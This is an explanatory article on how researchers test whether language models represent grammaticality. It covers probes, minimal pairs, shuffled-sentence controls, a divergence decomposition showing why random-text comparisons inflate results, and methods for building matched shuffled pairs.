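# Testing whether language models represent grammaticality: shuffled sentences, minimal pairs and the problem with random text

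## What is being measured, and what it is compared with

Studies of grammaticality in language models test whether the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence differ between sentences that obey the rules of their language and sentences that break them. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next, given the words so far. Training only adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well, and most of that text has no labels showing which sentences are grammatical. If the numbers still differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, that matters to linguists, who have argued for decades about how much grammar a learner could pick up from examples alone.

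In the basic experiment, researchers run a model on a set of grammatical sentences and a set of ungrammatical ones, record its internal activations, and test whether a simple classifier can use them to tell the two sets apart. What a success shows depends heavily on the choice of ungrammatical set. Neither a string of random letters nor "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is a grammatical English sentence, but the random letters are far easier to detect, and a classifier might detect them without any information about grammar.

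### From a sentence to a score

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are typically words, pieces of words or single characters (Hao 2025, *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*). It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model turns each hidden state from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

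In the sentence "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the hidden state at "is" can carry information about the subject but not about "table", which comes later. To assess a whole sentence, researchers therefore tend to use the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this, as does *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) in most of its experiments. A full stop is the same token whatever precedes it, so any difference between two hidden states at the full stop must come from the rest of the sentence.

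A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off hidden states. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give the sentence a score. Researchers choose the weights using one set of labelled sentences, then test the probe on another. In the simplest version, the mass-mean probe, the weights are the difference between the average hidden state of the grammatical sentences and that of the ungrammatical ones. Researchers use simple probes because a powerful classifier might compute whether a sentence is grammatical from information about the individual words. A linear probe is much less able to do that, so its success is better evidence that the distinction was already in the hidden states.

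Separability is how well a probe can tell two sets of sentences apart when tested on sentences it wasn't trained on. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen grammatical sentence higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. When the sentences come in matched pairs, researchers also report paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher.

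Either number depends on the two sets of sentences as well as on the model. If every grammatical sentence in a collection ended in a full stop and none of the ungrammatical ones did, a probe could reach an AUC of 1 using punctuation alone, and a reader could not tell this from the AUC.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

Grammaticality is whether a sentence follows the rules of its language, regardless of what it means or how likely anyone is to produce it. The standard example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1957. The sentence is nonsense, and it was presumably very improbable before Chomsky wrote it down. English speakers still recognise it as well formed, but not its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". The two strings are a shuffled pair, which is a sentence and a reordering of exactly the same words.

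Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers. Chomsky warned against confusing it with grammaticality in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and gave examples of grammatical sentences that sound bad. One is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Another has as its subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". A reader with pencil and paper can work out that the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man. The rules of English allow this construction, but it overloads the listener's memory. Ungrammatical sentences can also sound acceptable. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule, because the verb should agree with the singular "key", yet people often make this mistake when a plural noun stands just before the verb, and a listener may well accept it. The example derives from work on agreement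 errors that the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller published in 1991.

Chomsky thought that grammaticality, like acceptability, is a matter of degree, though on a different scale. Probing experiments mostly ignore these degrees and label each sentence as either grammatical or ungrammatical.

String probability is the probability that a model assigns to a whole sentence. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Because such products are minute, researchers work with logarithms and add:

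log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | tokens 1 to N−1)

Grammatical sentences are not always more probable than ungrammatical ones. Futrell (2026) gives examples from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 assigns "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a new variant of Chomsky's sentence, a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order is eight times as probable. But it assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical sentence is 64 times as probable. Length also lowers a sentence's probability, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below one.

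A string's probability is an imperfect measure of its grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, argues that this is partly because probability reflects both how likely anyone is to want to convey the message and whether the message was put into words without error. Either factor can outweigh the other. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", which the paper explains by the fact that messages about a single moon are much more common.

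Researchers can therefore control for the message by comparing two strings that convey the same one, where only one string contains an error. The message then contributes about equally to both probabilities, and the remaining difference is due to grammar. In Futrell's example, GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". That difference is clear within the pair but would be obscured by the factor of 64 between the snails and the crustaceans. Hu and colleagues found the same contrast on a large scale with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much bigger model from Meta. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, however, the AUC never rose above 0.75, even after several corrections for length and word frequency.

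The linguist Roni Katzir has called the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models, and other critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, without another to compare it with. Asking the model "Is this sentence grammatical?" does not settle the matter, because answering takes more than knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Such a model could know sentence structure as well as any other and still fail to answer. Another option is to examine the model's hidden states, which are intermediate results of the computation that produces its probabilities. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a grammaticality distinction may exist there even where the final probabilities blur it.

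### One sentence beside four others

The choice of comparison is easiest to see with a single original sentence, "The key to the cabinets is on the table."

| Comparison | Example | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Xqo tvl rk ubz wpmhnagi yf od ckj fvstr. | Everything but the spacing and the full stop differs, beginning with the fact that these are not English words. |
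| Random words | Seven under green vote yesterday of lamp him percent. | The words are real but they are different words, so vocabulary, topic and word frequency change along with the grammar. |
| Shuffled words | Table the is to cabinets on key the the. | The words are the same, and only their order has changed, though the meaning and the familiar word sequences go with it. |
| One agreement error | The key to the cabinets are on the table. | A single word has changed, and the intended meaning is still plain. |

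Random characters and random words are loose comparisons. They mislead because they differ from grammatical sentences in more than grammar, and a probe can exploit any of those differences. The other two comparisons are tighter. Shuffling keeps exactly the same words but disrupts the whole sentence. The agreement error breaks one known rule and leaves nearly all of the sentence unchanged, so the two sentences form a targeted minimal pair.

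Neither control is automatic. A program that shuffles the original's words at random will sometimes produce a grammatical sentence, such as "The key to the table is on the cabinets", and label it ungrammatical. Researchers also use comparisons that don't fit any single row of the table. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on sentences from ordinary text and copies damaged by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five tokens, or scrambling a stretch of five. Insertion adds new vocabulary, deletion shortens the sentence, and the local scramble changes only the order.

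Both of the tighter controls are older than the models they now test. Brain-imaging researchers looking for the regions that combine words into sentences have compared the brain's response to a sentence with its response to a scrambled sentence or a list of unconnected words. A region that only recognises words should respond to all of these, so a stronger response to the sentence suggests that the region does more than recognise words. The minimal pair comes from linguistics, where researchers often argue for a rule by comparing two sentences that differ only in whether they obey it. Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen brought targeted pairs of this kind to language-model testing in 2018, and much of the test material since then has come from BLiMP, an English collection of 67 sets of minimal pairs.

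### Four claims a result might support

If a probe separates the two sets well, researchers or their readers might take this as support for any of four claims, ranging from weak to strong.

1. The model registers that its input is odd. Its hidden states differ between text that resembles the training text and text that does not. Separating the original sentence from random characters supports this and nothing further.

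2. The model registers word order. Its hidden states differ when the same words arrive in a different sequence. A shuffled pair can support this, because a bare record of which words occurred would be identical for both members. It need not involve grammar. Sequences such as "table the" and "the the" hardly ever occur in English, and a tally of which words tend to follow which would be enough to catch them.

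3. The model represents grammaticality as such. One and the same distinction in the hidden states covers violations that otherwise have little in common, such as a wrong verb form, a missing word or a scrambled clause, and it does not reduce to improbability or implausibility. A probe that detects only agreement errors falls short of this, since it may have found a check on number and nothing more general. A probe that had really found grammaticality should also put "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" on the same side as sensible sentences.

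4. The model represents sentence structure and uses it. In the running example, the hidden states would have to reflect that "the key to the cabinets" is one phrase with "key" at its head, and the model would have to draw on this in predicting "is". The neighbouring words are no help here, because "cabinets are" is an ordinary sequence in English and points to the wrong verb. Nor is a probe enough by itself: information can be present in a hidden state without affecting anything the model goes on to do. Researchers have to alter the representation and check whether the predictions change.

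The claim that a language model represents syntactic structure needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The second may look like evidence of the first because in generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded, an ungrammatical sentence is often one to which the grammar can assign no legitimate structure. Li and Kim argue from experiments with 25 models that language models have a general representation of grammaticality, but they write that they have not yet linked the boundary their probes find to any representation of syntactic structure, and that the mechanism that places a sentence on one side or the other remains unknown.

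## Why random text makes the separation look larger

Random text is a convenient source of ungrammatical strings because a short program can produce any amount of it, and hardly any of it will be grammatical by accident. But a probe may be able to distinguish it from real sentences by vocabulary alone.

### From random characters to real words

Random characters give a probe more clues unrelated to grammar than other kinds of random text do. A model's vocabulary has no tokens for words such as "wpmhnagi", so the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks them into short fragments that rarely occur together in ordinary text. A probe could succeed by detecting these fragments. The training text also contained very little like this input, so the hidden states may be unusually large or point in an unusual direction, and a probe could detect that instead.

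Drawing tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary is a slightly tighter control, but the tokens include word fragments, bits of computer code and characters from other scripts. Restricting the draw to whole English words removes most of these but leaves word frequency as a clue. Roughly one word in twenty is "the" in ordinary English, compared with an average of one in 50,000 in a uniform draw from 50,000 words. Most of the words in such a draw are ones a typical reader rarely sees.

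Drawing words in proportion to their frequency removes that clue, but the combinations of words still differ from those in real sentences. A sentence about beekeeping tends to contain several words about beekeeping, whereas independent draws might give "the", "parliament", "of", "honey" and "said", or three articles and no verb.

The most closely matched random text takes its words from unrelated sentences in the same collection. Words drawn from a general frequency list can still differ in vocabulary from the grammatical sentences, for example if the sentences come from Victorian novels and the frequencies come from the web. Pooling the words of the novels' sentences and redistributing them at random makes the overall word counts identical. However, each string still mixes words from different topics, and a probe can detect that.

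Reading the hidden state at the full stop does not remove these clues, because that state contains information about all the words before it. As a precaution, Li and Kim subtract from each hidden state the average of all the hidden states for the same token. This would remove the identity of the full stop but leave the information about earlier words, including these clues.

Odd words and bad grammar are easy to confuse in random text, but they can occur separately. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) compares an older type of language model with brain recordings from people who listened to ordinary Dutch sentences, lists of real words without syntax, and "Jabberwocky", in which invented words replace most of the real ones but the articles, conjunctions and grammatical endings remain. An English equivalent would be "The florps snibbed a drell." A probe trained to tell sentences from random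 characters might well misclassify this sentence as ungrammatical because of its odd tokens, and misclassify a list of common words as grammatical.

### Splitting the difference into content and order

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be used to work out how much of the difference between sentences and random text comes from the words and how much from their order. It is a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of A from B, written D(A||B), is the average, over strings drawn from A, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each string is under A than under B. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If every string that A produces is eight times as probable under A as under B, the divergence is 3 bits.

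Consider only strings of n words, and three ways of producing them:

- P is the distribution of real n-word sentences.
- S takes a sentence from P and rearranges its words, giving every ordering an equal chance.
- Q draws n words independently from a fixed list of word probabilities, which must include every word that occurs in the real sentences.

Then:

D(P||Q) = D(P||S) + D(S||Q)

The term D(P||S) is the order part, the difference between real sentences and shuffled ones. The term D(S||Q) is the content part, the difference between shuffled sentences and random words.

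The proof is short. For any string x that P can produce,

log [P(x) / Q(x)] = log [P(x) / S(x)] + log [S(x) / Q(x)]

Averaging each term over the real sentences turns the left side into D(P||Q) and log [P(x) / S(x)] into D(P||S). The remaining term, log [S(x) / Q(x)], averages to D(S||Q). D(S||Q) is defined as an average over shuffled sentences, but averaging over real sentences gives the same value, because S(x) / Q(x) depends only on which words x contains, and shuffling doesn't change them. All orderings of the same words are equally probable under S, and also under Q, because the product of the word probabilities doesn't depend on their order.

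If researchers use shuffled sentences instead of random words, the content part disappears and only the order part, D(P||S), remains. The order part is at most log n!, where n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1. S(x) is the average of P over all n! orderings of x, and one of those orderings is x itself, so S(x) is at least P(x) / n!. The ratio P(x) / S(x) is therefore at most n!, which gives the limit of log n!. The order part reaches this limit when the words in each sentence are all different and real sentences use them in only one order.

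This example uses assumed numbers. The strings are five words long, and Q draws each word uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each random word then has log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits of entropy, which gives 78 bits for the string. A word of real text is assumed to have 10 bits of entropy when its context is ignored, the same as a uniform choice among 1,024 words. Five such words have at most 50 bits, and less if some of them help to predict the others. The content part is therefore at least 78 − 50 = 28 bits. The order part is at most log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits, since five words have at most 120 orderings. On these assumptions, word order accounts for at most a fifth of the total difference.

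Random characters are worse. If every word has five letters, there are 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, possible strings for each word. That is 23.5 bits per word instead of 15.6, which raises the content part to at least 67 bits.

The content part splits in two. Let M be the distribution that draws words independently, each with its frequency in the real sentences. The same kind of argument gives D(S||Q) = D(S||M) + D(M||Q) when Q is uniform. The term D(M||Q) comes from word frequency, and D(S||M) comes from which words tend to occur together, including the effect of topic. In the five-word example, word frequency accounts for exactly 28 bits, and co-occurrence adds an amount that the assumptions don't determine.

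All three parts are easy to compute for an invented language whose only two-word sentences are "dogs bark" and "cats purr", which are equally common. Its vocabulary has eight words, four of which appear in neither sentence.

| Source of strings | Number of equally likely strings | Divergence of real sentences from this source | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 2 | 0 bits | – |
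| Shuffled sentences | 4 | 1 bit | Word order: 1 bit |
| Words drawn by frequency | 16 | 3 bits | Company of words: 2 bits |
| Words drawn uniformly | 64 | 5 bits | Word frequency: 2 bits |

A classifier can use 5 bits of difference to separate "dogs bark" from uniformly drawn words, and 4 of those bits are about which words occur.

### A score that ignores word order

If a score depends only on how many times each word occurs in a string, its AUC on shuffled pairs is exactly 0.5.

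Suppose a test uses N sentences and one shuffled copy of each. Sentence i and its copy have the same words, so they have the same score, sᵢ. The AUC compares every sentence with every copy, which makes N² comparisons. A comparison counts 1 if the sentence scores higher, 0 if the copy does, and ½ if they tie, as in Wang and colleagues' formula.

Consider two different sentences, i and j. If sᵢ is higher than sⱼ, comparing i with the copy of j counts 1, and comparing j with the copy of i counts 0. If sᵢ equals sⱼ, both comparisons count 0.5. Either way they add up to 1, so the N(N−1) comparisons between different sentences contribute N(N−1)/2. Each sentence also ties with its own copy, which contributes N/2. The sum is N²/2, and dividing by N² gives 0.5.

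This holds exactly for any such score and any number of pairs, as long as the test set contains every sentence and its copy. If a few copies are missing, the two lists of scores no longer match. The copy must also contain the same tokens as the original. If "The" becomes "the" when it moves away from the start of the sentence, the score might reflect the change in capitalization.

Unlike a shuffled sentence, random text need not contain the same words as the real sentence, so a very crude score can separate the two well. Suppose the 100 most common words make up half of ordinary text, and a five-word string scores 1 if it contains any of them and 0 otherwise. If the words in real sentences were independent, about 97% of five-word sentences would score 1. A word drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a 0.2% chance of being one of the 100, so about 1% of random strings would score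 1. The AUC would be 0.98. The score doesn't use grammar, and its AUC on shuffled pairs would fall to 0.5.

Researchers can run the same test on a probe trained to tell sentences from random words. If the probe has learned only vocabulary, its AUC on shuffled pairs will be 0.5.

### What the calculation leaves open

The identity applies to strings, but a probe works with hidden states, where word order might have a large effect and word frequency a small one. The probe might also use only some of the information in them. So even if the content part is four times the size of the order part, the probe doesn't necessarily rely on content four times as much.

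A larger divergence also doesn't have to mean a much higher AUC. An ideal classifier that knew the probabilities could do very well on either comparison. If five different words had only one possible order in real sentences, the classifier would fail only on the one shuffle in 120 that restores the original. The problem with random text is the conclusion people draw from it, because a high AUC against random text has many possible explanations, and most of them have nothing to do with grammar.

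Separating content from order only roughly separates everything else from grammar. Some of the content part is grammatical, since no ordering of five articles makes an English sentence. Shuffling the words of real sentences removes that clue too, so detecting that a string lacks a verb does not improve a probe's score. Some of the order part is also unrelated to grammaticality. "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" are both grammatical, but one is more common, and this adds to the difference between P and S.

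A loose comparison is reasonable when the question is broad. Neuroscientists often locate the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words such as "REDENTION ZOOD CRE". *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) describes this as a reliable way to find areas that respond to language and not to other tasks. It would be a poor way to find areas that respond specifically to grammar, because strings of non-words lack meaning as well as grammar.

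*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) adapts the method to language models and compares more closely matched text. For each grammatical phenomenon, it compares activations for grammatical sentences with those for the corresponding ungrammatical ones, and selects the 1% of units whose activations differ most reliably in size. A unit that merely responds to real English words should not be selected, since both sets of sentences consist of real English words.

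### Evidence from models

Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with the idea that some comparisons are much easier than others. Using six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with one to nine billion parameters, they trained some probes on damaged sentences and others on BLiMP's minimal pairs. They then tested each kind of probe on the other kind of sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Paired accuracy |
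|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Damaged sentences | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Damaged sentences | BLiMP | 0.71–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

The probes trained on subtle violations detected crude damage almost perfectly, but those trained on crude damage did much worse on subtle violations. A probe with an AUC of 0.98 on damaged sentences may therefore score lower on agreement errors.

This evidence about random text is only suggestive. The two kinds of probe had different training data, so the asymmetry might partly reflect what each could learn. The researchers also chose which layers to read based on performance on damaged sentences, then used those layers for both kinds of probe, which may have raised the scores on damaged sentences. The damaged sentences are also not random text, since most of each sentence is usually left intact. They may be easy to detect for a purely grammatical reason, because deleting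 or inserting several words can break several rules at once.

However, about a third of them share a weakness with random text. The researchers drew the inserted words uniformly from a list of all the distinct words in their collection, so a rare name was as likely to be chosen as "the". One result was "They had to Krenz do it." A probe could detect that "Krenz" is rare or off topic without detecting that it is in a grammatically impossible position.

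A study of arithmetic shows that a perfect score can mean little. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish language from simple arithmetic using the hidden state at the last token. The language set contained ordinary text in five languages and questions with numerical answers, such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" The arithmetic set contained equations in digits and in words. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and report 100% accuracy at every layer after the embedding layer, which looks up an initial vector for each token.

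But the classifiers also reached 100% when separating ordinary text from the questions with numerical answers, and equations in digits from the same equations in words. Almost any difference between two sets of text was enough for perfect separation. The set-up may explain some of these results. The researchers entered ordinary text on its own but put an instruction to answer with numbers alone before every other kind of input, so a classifier could have separated ordinary text from the rest by detecting the instruction. The instruction can't explain how the classifiers separated equations in digits from equations in words, or numerical questions from equations, because it preceded all of these.

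Differences in vocabulary could still explain the separation that Kisako and colleagues found. They argue that token differences cannot explain it because the separation was imperfect at the embedding layer. But most of their inputs ended in a question mark, and at that layer the last hidden state reflects only the question mark. One layer later, it can include information from every earlier token. The spelled-out equations are a better control because they remove the digits, though they still use a narrow set of words such as "times" and "minus".

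The researchers then gave the trained classifiers problems that require both language and arithmetic, including school word problems. The classifiers labelled all of them as language. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models represent arithmetic differently depending on the format of the task. A simpler possibility is that the classifiers had learned what equations look like. Either way, a classifier with 100% accuracy on its own test set did not detect arithmetic in general.

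An appendix to the same study plots hidden states from Gemma-2-9b-it for English sentences, shuffled sentences and arithmetic. Both kinds of sentence lie far from the arithmetic from early on. The English and shuffled sentences start close together and drift apart over the layers, but the gap between them is smaller. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and the study gives no figures for the distances. The plots are also two-dimensional projections of vectors with thousands of dimensions, chosen to show the directions in which the data vary most. Adding a distant set such as arithmetic can therefore make any two other sets look close, even if a probe could separate them perfectly.

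The most informative experiment would use one model and one set of sentences, and compare the sentences with random text, shuffled copies and copies with a single error. A brief search found no study that does this. The closest is an older study about predicting brain activity. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, and brain scans of ten people reading 627 sentences. Kauf and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the brain's response to a sentence from GPT2-xl's hidden state at the final full stop. They then altered the sentence they gave to GPT2-xl and checked how well the new hidden state predicted the response to the original. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and actual responses.

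| Input to GPT2-xl | Correlation with the response to the original |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Three, five or seven such swaps | 0.29 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| A different sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words, same length | 0.03 |
| A random sentence from the collection | 0.01 |

Reversing the entire sentence lowered the score by 0.08, while replacing its words with random ones lowered it by 0.32. The larger drop came from having the wrong words. Random sentences, which are grammatical, did as badly as the random word lists, with no significant difference between the two. Someone who compared only the original sentences with the random word lists would see a large effect and might wrongly attribute it to the loss of sentence structure.

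The study's score is based on predicting the brain's response to a sentence, which depends heavily on what the sentence is about, so the score favours content and doesn't measure grammaticality. Kauf and colleagues also compared the hidden states directly and found a broadly similar pattern in the last layer. The average correlation with the original's hidden state was 0.95 after a single swap, 0.66 when only the nouns remained and 0.39 for random words. These correlations measure how far an alteration moves a sentence from its original, not how easily a classifier can separate altered sentences from originals. A shuffled sentence could stay very close to its original and still be easy to classify if shuffling moves most sentences in roughly the same direction.

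## Building shuffled pairs

A sentence and its shuffled copy contain the same words, so they don't differ in vocabulary or topic. But shuffling can leave a misplaced capital letter, a stray space or a full stop in the middle of the sentence, and a probe can use any of these to identify the copy.

### From a source sentence to a matched copy

Researchers start with complete sentences from edited text, because headings and fragments may be ungrammatical even before shuffling. Shuffling tends to disrupt short sentences less than long ones. When a program puts n words in random order, each pair of neighbours has a 1 in n chance of staying together in the same order, so a five-word sentence keeps 20% of its neighbouring pairs on average and a 20-word sentence keeps 5%. Very long sentences, however, are tedious to check by hand. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski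 and colleagues, 2018) used sentences of 5 to 28 words.

The next choice is how strongly to shuffle. The examples below show what four common methods can do to "The key to the cabinets is on the table", which has eight pairs of neighbouring words.

| Method | Possible result | Original pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | The to key the cabinets is on the table. | 5 |
| Permute a five-word window | The key is the on to cabinets the table. | 2 |
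| Reorder blocks of three words | The cabinets is the key to on the table. | 6 |
| Permute the whole sentence | Table the is to cabinets on key the the. | 0 |

Reordering blocks moves every word in the first two-thirds of the sentence but separates only two pairs of adjacent words. It suits a researcher who wants to disrupt the overall structure while keeping short, familiar sequences intact. Whatever the method, each sentence needs its own random draw. If every nine-word sentence got the same reordering, a probe could learn to detect that arrangement.

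The full stop has to stay at the end, because researchers usually read the hidden state there. If it moved, the probe would read an ordinary word in the shuffled copy and a full stop in the original, and could separate them by that difference alone. Commas and quotation marks inside the sentence also cause problems, because they look odd almost anywhere else. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) removes all punctuation before shuffling and converts the text to lower case. A researcher who needs a full stop can then add one to both sentences.

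Even in lower case, the original and shuffled sentences can contain different tokens, because many tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of the word's token. For example, "table" at the start of a text and "table" after a space are different tokens with different initial vectors. For this reason, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, used the versions with a space when they compared the probabilities of two words in mid-sentence. The table below compares the original with the whole-sentence permutation, for a tokenizer that works this way and has a single token for each word. A raised dot stands for the space.

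| Treatment of the two sentences | Tokens only in the original | Tokens only in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Move the words and change nothing else | The, ·table | ·The, table |
| Capitalize the copy's first word and no other | The, ·table | Table, an extra ·the |
| Put everything in lower case | the, ·table | table, an extra ·the |
| Put everything in lower case and add a space at the start | none | none |

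Only the last treatment gives both members of a pair the same tokens. Some tokenizers add the initial space automatically. With those that don't, shuffling can even change the number of tokens, because a vocabulary may include "·cabinets" but not "cabinets", and the tokenizer splits the word into pieces when it comes first. Another solution is to leave the first word in place and shuffle the rest. Comparing the two sorted lists of tokens takes one line of code and catches all of these mismatches.

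The shuffle should move whole words. Moving pieces of words independently produces strings that aren't words, which a probe could detect as easily as random characters. In an example from Mayer Martins and colleagues, a tokenizer splits the Czech word "maluje" ("paints") into "ma" and "luje". When they trained models on shuffled text in ten European languages, the models predicted the text less well if the shuffle had broken up words. The difference was largest in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to split into more pieces.

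Researchers also have to discard reorderings that happen to be grammatical, such as "On the table is the key to the cabinets". The running example has 60,480 distinct orders, because three of its nine words are "the". A few dozen of these, around one in a thousand, are grammatical or nearly so. Grammatical reorderings are more common when only a few words move. For example, swapping two words turns "He quickly left" into "He left quickly".

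A parser or a language model can flag shuffled copies that might still be grammatical for a person to check. Discarding every copy that a language model assigns a high probability is riskier, because the remaining copies are then all improbable, and a probe that had learned only to detect improbable text would do well on them.

The last step is to check a sample by hand, with originals mixed in so that the checker can't assume every sentence is bad. If the checker finds no grammatical sentences among 200 shuffled copies, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Researchers should also keep both sentences of each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets.

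### Grading the shuffle

The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, lets researchers vary the strength of a shuffle continuously. It measures how far an order is from the original by counting swaps of neighbouring words. The distance d(π) of an order π is the smallest number of such swaps that restores the original. The model then gives each order the probability

P(π) = e^(−θ·d(π)) / Z(θ)

where e is about 2.718 and θ is a number that the researcher chooses. Z(θ) is the sum of e^(−θ·d) over all possible orders, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

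When θ is large and positive, orders close to the original are much more likely than distant ones, so the shuffle is mild and mostly local. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. When θ is negative, orders far from the original are more likely, and a large negative value almost always reverses the sentence. For example, "the dog barked" has six possible orders, and at θ = 0.69 each additional swap away from the original halves an order's probability.

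| Order | Swaps | θ = 2 | θ = 0.69 | θ = 0 | θ = −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog barked | 0 | 76% | 38% | 17% | 5% |
| dog the barked | 1 | 10% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| the barked dog | 1 | 10% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| dog barked the | 2 | 1% | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| barked the dog | 2 | 1% | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| barked dog the | 3 | 0.2% | 5% | 17% | 38% |

A program can draw from this distribution by placing the words one at a time, without listing every order, which would be impossible for a long sentence. At θ = 0.69, it puts "dog" after "the" with probability 2/3 and before it with probability 1/3. It then puts "barked" at the end, in the middle or at the front with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The original order therefore has a probability of 2/3 × 4/7, or 38%, as in the table.

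For any positive θ, the original order is the most likely result, so anyone building pairs has to redraw whenever it comes up. The same θ also produces more swaps in a longer sentence. At θ = 0.69, a three-word sentence gets 0.9 swaps on average and a nine-word sentence gets about 6.3. A uniformly random order of nine words is 18 swaps from the original on average, and the reverse order is 36 swaps from it.

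Mayer Martins and colleagues used the Mallows model to create artificial variants of each language and trained a small model from scratch on each variant. They drew one order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so that the shuffling would add almost no randomness. The models' predictions were worst around θ = 0. They were almost as good for reversed sentences as for the originals, presumably because reversal is perfectly regular and keeps neighbours next to each other. An existing English model hasn't been trained on reversed English in this way, so this result doesn't mean that it would predict reversed sentences as well as normal ones.

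The number of swaps measures distance from the original order and is a poor guide to grammaticality. A single swap produces the ungrammatical "The to key the cabinets is on the table". The grammatical "On the table is the key to the cabinets" takes 23 swaps, more than the average for a random order. If a probe's score falls steadily as θ approaches zero, the probe is sensitive to some kind of disorder, but it may only be detecting the loss of familiar word pairs.

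Conneau and colleagues used the smallest possible shuffle in a test called bigram shift (a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words). Half of the sentences are intact. In the other half, a program has swapped two random neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?" A classifier has to identify the intact sentences from a single vector representing each one. The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000.

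| Basis for the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | 50.6% |
| Which words occur | 49.5% |
| Average of the word vectors | 50.8% |
| Which pairs of neighbouring words occur | 63.8% |
| Best of the trained networks | 83.6% |
| Human judges | 98.0% |

The methods that ignore word order score at chance, as they should. Human judges fall slightly short of 100%, at least partly because some swaps leave an acceptable sentence. The fourth row is a reason for caution, because a crude record of word pairs beats chance by almost 14 points even though most swaps break only three pairs and many of the resulting pairs would be too rare to appear in the training sentences. Shuffling a whole sentence breaks nearly all of its pairs, so a record of word pairs should detect it much more easily.

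The networks in this test are from 2018 and predate the models in current probing studies. The best one was trained to turn sentences into parse trees, so its score doesn't show what a network can learn from plain text alone.

### A recipe that mixes three kinds of damage

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and out-of-copyright books. If a passage contained quotation marks, they kept only the quoted text. They then assigned a third of the sentences to each of three kinds of damage and skipped any that were too short.

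| Damage | Example | Same words? | Same length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one to five random words | "Analysts agreed." → "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed." | No | No |
| Delete one to five words | "What is his usual food, Nelly?" → "What his , Nelly?" | No | No |
| Permute five neighbouring tokens | "Have you been reading Spencer?" → "you reading Spencer Have been?" | Yes | Yes |

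Only the permutation produces shuffled pairs. Insertion lengthens sentences and deletion shortens them, by about three words on average, so length alone is not much use for separating the pooled sets. Rare words are a more serious clue, because the inserted words are drawn uniformly and roughly half of the distinct words in most large collections occur only once. The program also built its word list from unbroken runs of letters, which splits "I'll" into "I" and "ll", so some of the insertions may not be words. Drawing the inserted words in proportion to their frequency would fix most of these problems.

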